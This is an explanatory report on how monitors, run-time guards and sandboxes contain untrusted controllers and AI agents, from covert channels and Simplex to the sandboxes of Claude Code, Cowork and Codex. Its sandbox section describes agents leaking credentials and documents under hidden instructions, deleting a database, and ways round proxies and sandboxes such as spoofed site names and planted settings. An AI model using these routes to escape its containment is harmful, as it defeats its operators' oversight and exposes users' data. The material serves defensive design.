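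Holding back an action works only if the action can wait. If the agent needs the bank's reply to a debit before it can decide what to do next, holding back the debit stops the job. The designers must also be able to specify beforehand any action the monitor inserts. A monitor can add a missing log entry, but not a missing warning that depends on understanding the user's situation.

### Keeping secrets

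Information is harder to contain than actions. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to prevent a program that handles someone's data from passing it to anyone else. He considered a customer who uses a service written by a stranger, and pointed out that the customer will generally see no sign of a leak.

A confined program can leak data through its declared outputs, such as the bill for its services, or by writing to a file that others can read. It can also use a covert channel, a mechanism that nobody intended for communication. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* gives system load, locks on shared files and power consumption as examples. Suppose a confined program with no network access shares a processor with a program that has it. The confined program uses the processor heavily for a second to signal a 1 and sits idle for a second to signal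 a 0, while the other program measures how fast its own work runs. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, without either program doing anything that an access list would forbid.

Engineers can close many covert channels by ending the sharing that makes them possible, for example by giving the untrusted program its own machine. But sharing also makes computers cheap to run. To hide timing signals on a shared machine, designers would have to give each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, and users could still measure timing with their own clocks.

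The rule "no secret leaks" also falls outside Schneider's framework for a more basic reason. Suppose two programs read a secret that is either 0 or 1. One always prints 1, and the other prints the secret. If the secret is 1, both print 1, so a monitor following that single run can't tell the harmless program from the leaking one. The difference appears only when you compare what each program prints for a secret of 0.

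Finkbeiner, in *Temporal Hyperproperties*, describes secrecy in the same way, as a comparison of outputs across runs with different secret inputs. For programs that make no random choices, the requirement is

$$\forall \sigma,\sigma' \in S:\ \mathrm{in}(\sigma)=\mathrm{in}(\sigma') \Rightarrow \mathrm{out}(\sigma)=\mathrm{out}(\sigma')$$

where $S$ is the set of the program's possible runs, and "in" and "out" cover only what outsiders may know. Any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, whatever the secret. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so for a model the comparison has to be between the probabilities of different outputs.

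Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) introduced that term for requirements on whole sets of runs. If a program never does something bad, it still won't after a monitor blocks some of its runs, but blocking runs can break a hyperproperty such as secrecy. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* warns that a secure system can become insecure when designers narrow its behaviour. Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains a customer's PIN. An outsider who can get an agent to send four-digit numbers can learn the PIN by noticing which message doesn't arrive.

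In practice, a monitor protects secrets by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check on a single run. One such rule is "no sending after reading", which also blocks harmless messages. Some newer defences for agents try to block fewer harmless messages by tracking where each piece of information came from. But in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, trusted and untrusted text entered the model together, which makes it hard to tell which text influenced a later message.

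### Harms that no rule captures

Some harms begin at a definite moment that no monitor can recognise. Suppose a nurse asks a model for a drug dose and the model gives a dangerous one. "The model never gives a wrong dose" is a safety property, because the violation happens as soon as the answer appears. But Schneider's automata need tests that a program can compute from the current step and the recorded state. A pharmacist can supply one such test by setting a maximum dose for each drug, but a dose below the maximum will pass even if it is wrong for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

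To catch that error, the monitor would need the patient's records and enough medical knowledge to judge the answer. It would then be about as complicated as the model, and nobody could give it the complete analysis that Anderson required. Ammann likewise argues that kernels offer little practical advantage once they are as complex as the software they control.

A boundary also can't rule out work that is subtly wrong. An agent that keeps a company's accounts might record a repair as an investment. The entry has the right format, the columns balance, and the agent had permission to make it. A monitor can check that the columns balance, but checking the category requires knowing what the money bought. The mistake may go unnoticed until someone relies on the accounts months later.

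Damage can also consist of steps that are each permitted. An app with permission to upload one video may be able to upload hundreds, but a monitor that counts uploads can stop it. Harmful combinations of different actions are harder to stop. An agent might have permission to update suppliers' bank details and to pay invoices. If a fraudulent email persuades it to do the first and then the second, the company pays a thief. A monitor could delay payments to any account that has just changed, but only if someone anticipated this combination. Anticipating every combination is difficult because an agent with 50 kinds of action has 2,500 possible sequences of two actions and 125,000 of three.

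The principle of fail-safe defaults would suggest permitting only approved sequences of steps. That would suit a job that is always done the same way, but companies mostly use agents for jobs that vary. Pirch and colleagues point out that even a skill, a written description of how an agent should do a task, doesn't fix the steps. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else the model has read.

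The combination may also involve several agents. Schneider shows that monitors working together enforce all their separate rules, but those rules may still allow something the company wanted to forbid. Suppose two agents each have a monitor that forbids sending after reading. One agent reads a confidential file and passes a summary to the other as the result of a task. The other agent, which has read no file, emails the summary to a customer. Neither agent has broken its rule, but the confidential information has left the company. A single monitor over both agents could prevent this by treating the handover as part of one run. It would then block every email the second agent tried to send after the first had read a file, including emails unrelated to the file.

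## How can a simple guard keep an untrusted controller safe?

An aircraft keeps moving after its controller stops, so its guard needs a replacement for the controller. In what engineers call run-time assurance, a monitor watches the system while it operates, and a backup controller takes over or changes the command when the main controller is about to cause an accident.

The main controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. At about the third call, a guard that the Air Force had begun fitting in 2014 rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet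 above the ground. The guard's calculation did not depend on why the jet was diving, so it would have acted the same way if a neural network had been flying.

### The Simplex architecture

Most designs of this kind descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s and Sha described in a 2001 article. It combines an advanced controller, which does the job well but which nobody can verify, with a baseline controller that is simple enough to verify but may do little more than stop. A decision module, which engineers also verify, chooses between them. The module switches to the baseline controller when the advanced controller's next command would lead to a state from which the baseline controller can't guarantee safety, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

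Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that a decision module can't simply check whether the next state is safe, because physical systems have inertia. By the time the state is unsafe, or even nearly unsafe, it may be too late to act.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate two sets of states, where a state includes everything needed to predict the motion, such as position and speed. The constraint set $C_A$ contains every state that breaks no rule at present. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour belongs to it, since it hasn't hit anything yet. The safe set $C_S$ is a smaller set inside $C_A$ that the system, once in it, never leaves:

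$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

The speeding car is not in the safe set, because no braking could stop it in two feet. Whether a state is safe depends on which controller is acting. In Simplex the relevant controller is the backup, and Phan and colleagues call its safe set the recoverable region, $R$. Write $\beta(s)$ for the backup's command in state $s$, $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows when the system carries out command $a$, and $U$ for the states that count as accidents. Then $R$ is the largest set for which

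$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \varnothing$$

The decision module lets the advanced controller carry out $a$ only if $f(s,a)$ is in $R$. A better backup makes $R$ larger, which gives the advanced controller more freedom. For example, a car that can brake and swerve can recover from states in which a car that can only brake would crash.

### A vehicle approaching a wall

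Suppose a learned controller is driving a vehicle towards a wall at 10 m/s. The vehicle can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the backup controller only brakes, at 5 m/s². The guard checks the vehicle every half second. Between checks the learned controller can do anything the vehicle physically can, so the guard has to allow for the worst case, full acceleration towards the wall.

In half a second of full acceleration, the vehicle would travel $10 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 5.25$ m and reach 11 m/s. Braking from that speed takes $11^2/(2 \times 5) = 12.1$ m. The guard should therefore let the learned controller act only if the wall is at least 17.35 m away. For speed $v$, maximum acceleration $a$, braking $b$ and time between checks $T$, the condition is

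$$d \;\ge\; vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

If the condition holds at one check, the vehicle will still have room to brake at the next, whatever the learned controller does in between. If the condition fails, the guard brakes at once, and the vehicle has room to stop because the previous check guaranteed it. The same reasoning applies to every later check, so a vehicle that starts with enough room to brake never hits the wall.

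This argument makes no assumptions about the controller, which could be a neural network, a random number generator or a program written to cause a crash. It depends only on the most the engine can do in half a second. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying the guard doesn't become harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when someone changes the controller. Retraining a model weakens the evidence from its earlier tests but doesn't affect this proof.

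The proof shows only that the vehicle won't hit the wall. With a controller that always accelerates, the vehicle would still jerk forward, brake and never get anywhere. Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, and warn against using it to replace that confidence.

### When the numbers are wrong

The guarantee depends on several facts about the vehicle and fails if one of them is wrong. Suppose a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s². A guard still set for 5 m/s² would let the controller accelerate at 17.35 m from the wall, and the vehicle would hit it at about 4.9 m/s, or 18 km/h. A distance sensor that reads 2 m too high would cause an impact at about 4.5 m/s, even with braking at the full 5 m/s².

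Engineers can design for the worst case instead. Hobbs and colleagues recommend models that cover a range of behaviour rather than a single prediction. A guard designed for wet-road braking would need 20.4 m, so it would interrupt the controller 3 m earlier even on dry days. Checking more often recovers some of that distance. With ten checks a second and dry-road braking, the controller could act until 11.4 m from the wall, not much more than the 10 m the brakes need at that speed.

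A margin helps less if a sensor fails completely, and a guard that shares its sensors with the main controller fails at the same time. The proof by Phan and colleagues assumes that both controllers can access the system's full state. They note that engineers can often reconstruct missing information from earlier measurements, though this is prone to error. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which applies Simplex to mobile robots, suggests a backup that uses only reliable sensors to bring the robot to a safe state. For example, if the learned component judges distances from camera images, the guard could use radar.

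### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over. The vehicle would stay parked in front of the wall with its job unfinished. Their Neural Simplex design gives control back to the learned controller.

Returning control to the learned controller as soon as the condition holds again can make the vehicle brake repeatedly. Suppose the guard starts braking 17.3 m from the wall. Half a second later the vehicle is 12.9 m from the wall and moving at 7.5 m/s. The condition requires only 11.2 m at that speed, so the learned controller gets control back. If it accelerates again, the guard has to brake again at the next check. The vehicle is never in danger, but the repeated braking would be unpleasant for its passengers.

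Phan and colleagues propose two remedies. The guard can simulate the learned controller for some time ahead and return control only if it would not need to intervene again during that time, or it can wait until the vehicle is well clear of the switching boundary. Either choice is safe because the guard never returns control when it would immediately have to take it back. Their design also retrains the network while the backup is driving. The network keeps proposing commands, which the vehicle does not execute. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and the training penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

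### Checking a plan instead of proving the backup

Proving that a backup controller can keep fifteen fighter jets apart, whatever positions they reach, is much harder than proving that brakes stop a car. Mehmood and colleagues avoid that proof in their Black-Box Simplex design, where the backup can be a neural network and can even be wrong.

At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The backup produces a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere the system can remain safely forever. In the wall example, the plan might be to accelerate for half a second, then brake to a standstill and stay there. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the module discards it and continues with the last plan it stored. The system provably stays safe because it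 begins with a safe plan and the module only replaces that plan with another safe one.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this in a simulation of fifteen F-16s that had to cross a circle to the opposite side. Neural networks handled collision avoidance, and when they flew the planes directly, two aircraft collided. With the decision module, all fifteen crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart, moving like traffic on a roundabout.

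Their theorem would hold even if the decision module rejected every new plan. They therefore prove separately that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two parts work as well as possible. The guard also needs an accurate model of the system and enough computing time to check the plans.

The design needs a safe place for each plan to end, and some systems don't have one. A car can pull over and a drone can land. For a group of fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that don't intersect, to give people time to intervene. This only delays the problem, because the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel.

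For a single aircraft, the backup can now sometimes complete the flight. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes the first use of Garmin's automatic landing system in a real emergency. The system engaged automatically when a twin turboprop's cabin pressure fell too low, and it landed the aircraft near Denver. The two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but in cloud, ice and mountainous terrain they chose to leave the system in control. They might have landed safely themselves, so the event is better evidence that the backup works than that it prevented a crash.

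### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch is abrupt, since the vehicle's learned controller has full control at 17.4 m from the wall and none at 17.3 m. With a control barrier function, the guard can instead make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe.

Engineers choose a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For the vehicle, a suitable choice is the distance that would be left over after full braking, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$. The guard then limits how fast this spare distance may shrink:

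$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

If $\gamma$ is 1 per second, a vehicle with 6 m to spare may lose spare distance at no more than 6 m/s, and one with nothing to spare may not lose any. The spare distance can approach zero but can't fall below it. Working this out for an acceleration $u$ gives $u \le b(\gamma h/v - 1)$. Of all the commands that satisfy this limit, the guard passes on the one closest to what the controller requested. At 10 m/s, and with continuous checking, the limits are:

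| Distance to the wall | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 14 m | 2 m/s², the vehicle's maximum |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0, so the vehicle may hold its speed |
| 16 m | 6 m | −2 m/s², gentle braking |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s², full braking |

The ride is smoother, but at this setting the guard begins to restrict the controller at 24 m instead of 17.35 m. With a larger $\gamma$, the guard would leave the controller free for longer and then brake harder. Hobbs and colleagues give these smooth, minimal corrections as one reason run-time assurance has become popular.

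For a vehicle and a wall, $h$ can be written in one line, but finding such a function for a jet over mountains is far harder. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can instead define safety by whether a known backup manoeuvre, such as slamming on the brakes, would still work from the current state.

### Several rules at once

Real systems can cause harm in more than one way. In *SOTER on ROS*'s robot delivery example, the guard monitors for collisions, robots leaving their permitted area and flat batteries, and each danger needs a different response. A robot with a low battery should drive to its charger, but another robot may be in the way. The designers ranked the dangers by hand, with collisions first and batteries last, and left a systematic method for future work.

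Someone also has to decide which rules the guard should enforce. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) does this for a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation. It uses a method based on Leveson's work to formally analyze how accidents could happen, then derives safety constraints for a guard that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area.

A longer look-ahead makes a guard more cautious. *SOTER on ROS* shows this with a simulated drone exploring a square, walled area. When the guard checked more of the drone's planned route before each move, it kept the drone further from the walls. This gives more protection against collisions, but it would make a drone worse at inspecting the walls if that were its job.

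### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. On a real machine, the errors can cause expensive damage. A shield is a guard that replaces each unrecoverable action with a recoverable one during training, so the controller can practise without causing that damage.

Phan and colleagues found that this can leave the controller itself dangerously incompetent. They trained neural networks to balance an inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms for a million time steps each. In one version, the guard replaced every unrecoverable action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for such an action, and the guard then ended the attempt safely. The researchers tested each network from the same 1,000 random starting positions and stopped a trial at the network's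 first unrecoverable action.

The networks that had learned from replacements failed in all 1,000 trials, after about 15 time steps on average. The penalised networks produced no unrecoverable actions and lasted the full 500 steps in every trial. Training on the replacements had given the first group no examples of what happens after a bad action. This was a single simple task, and the researchers were promoting the winning method, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other systems. The experiment does show that a controller's good record behind a guard is poor evidence of how it would perform alone, so a lack of accidents during training is not enough reason to remove the guard.

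### A neural network on the taxiway

The aerospace company Collins applied these ideas to aircraft guidance in a demonstration. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and this estimate guides the steering. Aviation software rules require developers to show that a program does nothing beyond its requirements. Cofer saw no way to show this for the network, because nothing in its code can be traced to a design decision.

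The design followed F3269, a standard for drones from the standards body ASTM. In the version ASTM (2021) published, if a complex function is working incorrectly or driving the system towards an unsafe state, a safety monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. Cofer hoped that regulators would accept such monitors as sufficient, so that developers could update the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft.

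The guard in the taxiing demonstration estimated the aircraft's position in three independent ways. One used satellite navigation, another found the centre line with conventional image processing, and the third calculated movement from acceleration measurements. The guard used whichever estimate had the highest confidence. Glare that causes the neural network to fail may also cause conventional image processing to fail, but it won't affect satellite navigation.

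A second part of the guard used the estimate to predict where the aircraft would come to rest, then ordered it to continue normally, slow down or stop. The guard had a slow setting because stopping on a runway, where another aircraft may be about to land, is not a safe fallback. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A mathematical proof showed that the software making these choices followed its specification.

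To test the guard, the engineers deliberately trained two networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace presents the results as videos of a simulated defect with and without the guard. These runs show that the guard works against a defect its designers chose, but they don't provide a failure rate.

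Cofer questioned whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They could in this case because instruments can measure an aircraft's position without recognising objects, whereas a self-driving car's guard has to recognise pedestrians.

Collins later applied a similar design to avoiding other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a guard that predicts the paths resulting from a neural network's plan and from a backup plan, then chooses between the plans. The engineers tested it with a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. Serious flaws can also be unintentional. Cofer and two colleagues used a verification tool to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that at the minimum distance it didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft. A guard can catch that mistake, but its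 prediction depends on assumptions about what the other pilot will do.

NASA has also flown such guards on drones. Ancel (2024) describes tests of a guard for flights over cities, which ran independently of an autopilot that had not been verified to the necessary standard. The guard estimated the risk during the flight and could start an emergency procedure automatically or through a pilot.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

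The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the guard that saved the student pilot over Arizona, has the most substantial service record of any system described here. It uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, and flies a recovery manoeuvre if the jet comes too close to the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of flight tests before the system entered service included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

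Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave those figures as minimums when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) dates the news to 2 December 2026. The US Navy is to install the system on two of its jet types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

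The manufacturer has an interest in a high count, and counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. That judgement looks sound for at least some of the saves. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* quotes the Air Force Safety Center on two incidents in which the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The centre concluded that their own actions would have come too late. The record also fits the Air Force's expectations. Before the system entered service, officials projected that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of about 640 F-16s, according to DefenceTalk.

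A list of saves omits the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to crashes in which a controllable aircraft flew into the ground, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% figure is a claim about the system's capability rather than a count of outcomes.

Most of the design effort went into avoiding interference with pilots. One of the developers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16 and the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and conscious pilots ignored them or switched them off because they came so early. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* therefore ranks preventing nuisance warnings above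 recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because a guard protects nobody once its users have turned it off, but it also means that the designers couldn't simply add a generous safety margin, as a wall-avoiding vehicle's designers might for a wet road.

Published figures on unwanted activations are scarce. A test squadron pilot told Fighter Sweep that the squadron had experienced three in 1,000 flight hours, and that the system had also intervened once during a low attack run over rising ground. A rate of about one per 330 hours seems tolerable, but it is based on one pilot's recollection of one squadron.

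Pilots have generally accepted the system. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that after a year most trusted it to an appropriate degree, partly because it had saved lives. It also found that a display cue letting pilots anticipate an activation could change how they fly. If pilots begin to fly closer to the limit because they can see it, they will lose some of the margin the guard was meant to add.

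Auto GCAS also depends on equipment that can fail. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed in January 2026, a former instructor cautioned against blaming the accident on the missing system. He explained in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes data from the jet's mission computer and couldn't have acted if that computer had failed.

The record would be a weaker guide if a learned controller were flying. Trained pilots seldom dive towards the ground, so the guard seldom has to work. Suppose all 1,600 test recoveries succeeded. By the $3/n$ rule, the guard could still fail as often as about once in 530 activations. With human pilots, that many activations might take decades, but a poor learned controller that needed rescuing once an hour would reach that number in 530 flight hours. The proof for the vehicle and the wall holds for any controller because it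 assumes the guard never fails. With a guard that can fail, a better controller still makes the aircraft safer.

### Learned controllers in fighter jets

The US military has put learned controllers in charge of real fighters. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the X-62A, an experimental aircraft, proved that an AI agent could fly a jet in a dogfight. In July 2026, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the first flight of an otherwise standard F-16 with equipment that lets AI control it. The engineers added this equipment without changing the jet's core software, which should make it easier to show that existing protections still work. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control.

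These flights are evidence that a learned controller can do the job, but they are evidence for a guard only if it had to intervene. A pilot with a switch is also a slower guard than Auto GCAS. The student's jet in 2016 lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, and a pilot would need part of that time to realise that the AI had made a mistake. However, a pilot can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for. If the AI flew at a safe height towards the wrong aircraft, a ground-collision guard would not intervene.

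## How does a sandbox limit what an AI agent can reach?

A sandbox can work mainly by refusing an agent's commands, because a refusal usually just returns an error message and leaves the job waiting. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has. The designers' main decision is therefore what to put in that environment.

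### One command, from text to machine

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to install a package and run a project's tests. The model can only produce text, so it writes the two commands in an agreed format, and the software around it passes them to the operating system. That software may first check the commands against a list of permission rules, then run them, refuse them or ask the developer.

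Checking the wording of a command does not show what code the command will run. For example, a command to run a project's tests starts whatever programs the test files contain, and installing a package can run code that the package's author supplied. The stronger limits therefore apply to the running programs and any programs they start.

The operating system can limit which files those programs can access. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap starts a program with a view of the disk that contains only chosen folders. On Apple's computers, a built-in mechanism called Seatbelt does a similar job. The installer needs to write in the project folder, but it doesn't need access to the developer's photographs. Even read-only access can be dangerous, because developers often leave passwords and keys in ordinary files. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists ten kinds of file to check for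 before giving an agent access to a folder.

A program must make system calls to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A filter called seccomp can block the calls that an installer or a test doesn't need. Docker, a container tool, blocks about 44 by default. Each blocked call gives hostile code one less way to exploit a flaw in the kernel.

Designers can't close the network completely because the installer has to download the package. They usually block the sandbox's direct connections and route its traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards requests only to destinations on an allowlist. This is called egress filtering. Anthropic warns that its own proxy, by default, relies on the site name a program gives and doesn't decrypt the traffic. A program can therefore sometimes name an allowed site and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts traffic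 can check more, but it is harder to set up.

If the package comes from a company's private store, the request also needs a password or token. Anthropic recommends keeping the password or token outside the sandbox. The installer sends its request without the token, and the proxy adds it on the way out. A malicious package would then find no token in the sandbox to steal, but it could still send requests through the proxy with the token's permissions. If PocketOS had kept its token in such a proxy, the agent could still have deleted the database unless the proxy also refused deletions.

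Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox for Claude Code that limits its access to files and the network. Anthropic explained that neither limit works without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read, and an agent that can change any file could alter the system to give itself network access.

A sandbox also may not cover every part of the agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under permission rules. Connectors, the programs that link an agent to other services, run outside it without restriction. In the example, the installation and tests would run inside the sandbox, but a connector that posts the results to a chat channel would not. Anthropic therefore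 advises developers who leave the agent unattended to put the whole agent inside a boundary.

### What a sandbox shares with its host

A sandbox runs on a computer called its host, and a flaw in any software that the two share could let a program escape. Process-level restrictions, such as those from bubblewrap and Seatbelt, leave a program running directly on the host's kernel under extra rules. A container has its own view of the files, running programs and network, but it also uses the host's kernel.

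gVisor is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. Hostile code would have to defeat gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own. It runs on a hypervisor, software that divides the physical hardware among virtual machines.

The start-up times in this table come from *Sandlock* by Wang and Zheng (2026), who developed the process-level sandbox of that name. The slowdowns and the memory figure come from Anthropic's guide.

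| Type of isolation | What it shares with the host | What has to be free of serious flaws | Start-up time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level restrictions | The kernel | The kernel and the rules | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap | Very low |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | The kernel and the container's settings | About 300 ms | Someone must build and maintain an image of the software |
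| gVisor | Limited parts of the kernel | gVisor, and the parts of the kernel it uses | About 200 ms | Simple system calls take twice as long, and heavy opening and closing of files up to 10 to 200 times as long |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | The hardware | The hypervisor and the software that imitates devices | About 100 ms | Under 5 MiB of extra memory, but a more complex set-up |

A modern kernel is far too big for the complete analysis that Anderson required. gVisor and virtual machines expose less of it to hostile code. Anthropic rates both excellent if engineers set them up correctly. It cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because a hypervisor can have flaws too.

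How much a sandbox slows an agent down depends on the job. Installing a package can mean opening and closing thousands of small files, the kind of work gVisor slows down most, while pure calculation in the tests would run at full speed. Wang and Zheng stress start-up time because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Running thirty commands in thirty new containers would add nine seconds, compared with about a fifth of a second for Sandlock. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids most of that delay, but each command can then affect the next.

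### Three designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic's May 2026 account describes how the company chose among these options for three products. Its engineers based the level of isolation on how well a typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, and its files last only for the session. The user doesn't have to approve anything, and the code can't touch the user's own computer. The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems, and protects its customers from one another.

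Claude Code needs the developer's own files and command line, so it runs on the developer's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing to them, running a command or using the network. This seemed reasonable because developers can read commands and already install strangers' packages several times a week. Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue: users were paying less attention to the requests and accepting about 93% of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Inside it, the agent can read files and write in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access by default. After this change, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

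That figure comes from the company, as InfoQ (2026) notes, and it measures interruptions rather than harm. Suppose a developer used to see 100 prompts and refuse seven. After the change, the developer sees 16. If all seven doubtful requests are among those 16, the approval rate should drop to about 56%. If it is still near 93%, either the sandbox now handles some of the doubtful requests or people are still approving without looking. Anthropic's account doesn't give the new rate, but it does report that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users and also interrupt the agent more often. Its engineers expect this kind of supervision to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

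In the exercise where Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, the sandbox's closed network would have blocked the transfer unless the employee had approved the connection. But the sandbox lets the agent read files by default, so someone would have had to block access to the credentials file separately. The researchers later posted the successful prompt in the company's internal chat for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The researchers then added a marker to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

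Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for office workers. Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge shell commands, so its engineers wanted a boundary that never depends on the user's approval. They put Cowork in a virtual machine that can access only its own settings and a folder the user selects. The user's credentials stay outside, and the virtual machine gets a limited token that expires with the session. Users can make a folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. With the last setting, an agent renumbering a syllabus couldn't delete the file, but it could still overwrite the contents.

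In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. The engineers moved the program that runs the agent out of the virtual machine, but the code that the agent executes still runs inside. They consider the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network the code can reach. However, the virtual machine would no longer contain an attacker who exploited a flaw in the program they moved.

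### What an allowlist entry grants

Hidden instructions made Cowork send a user's documents to an attacker. The network filter checked only that the request was going to Anthropic's own service, which lets any customer upload files to their own account.

The engineers concluded that an allowlist entry gives an agent every function it can reach through the destination. If a company allows a code-hosting site so that its agent can download packages, the agent may also be able to publish the company's files there. The person who adds the entry is probably thinking only of the download. A shorter allowlist helps, but a single site that accepts uploads can be enough for a leak.

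Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that forwards only requests with the token issued to that virtual machine. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

Anthropic's engineers also conclude from this failure that the weakest part of a sandbox is usually the part its designers wrote themselves. gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors all worked, but the company's own network filter failed. Claude Code's start-up procedure had a similar weakness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a stranger's project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In each case Claude Code read something from the folder too early, and the engineers fixed the flaw by making it wait for the user's answer.

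The lesson fits Anthropic's experience, but it comes from a handful of failures at one company. It is also hard to follow completely, because mature tools can keep a program in a folder or block an address but can't check whether a Cowork session is using the right account. Anthropic had to write that check itself, so it fixed the flaw in one home-made proxy by building another.

### OpenAI's Codex

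OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shares many parts with Claude Code, including Seatbelt on Apple's computers and bubblewrap on Linux, so a serious flaw in either tool could affect both products. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which determines what a command can do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must ask for approval. By default, commands on a developer's machine can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and have no network access.

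Codex keeps a few places read-only even inside the project folder, including its own settings and the records of the version-control system, which stores the project's history. Anthropic explains in its documentation that an agent that can change the settings loaded at the next launch can plant a command that will then run outside the sandbox. This can happen even if the sandbox holds for the whole current session.

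For tasks that run on OpenAI's servers, Codex runs in two phases. During set-up, the environment has network access and any secrets the user has supplied, and it installs the packages. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default. In the running example, the tests would run with no password to steal and no network connection to send it over. A malicious package could still do harm during set-up, when the secrets and the network are both available, but text planted in a file couldn't mislead the agent then because the agent wouldn't have started.

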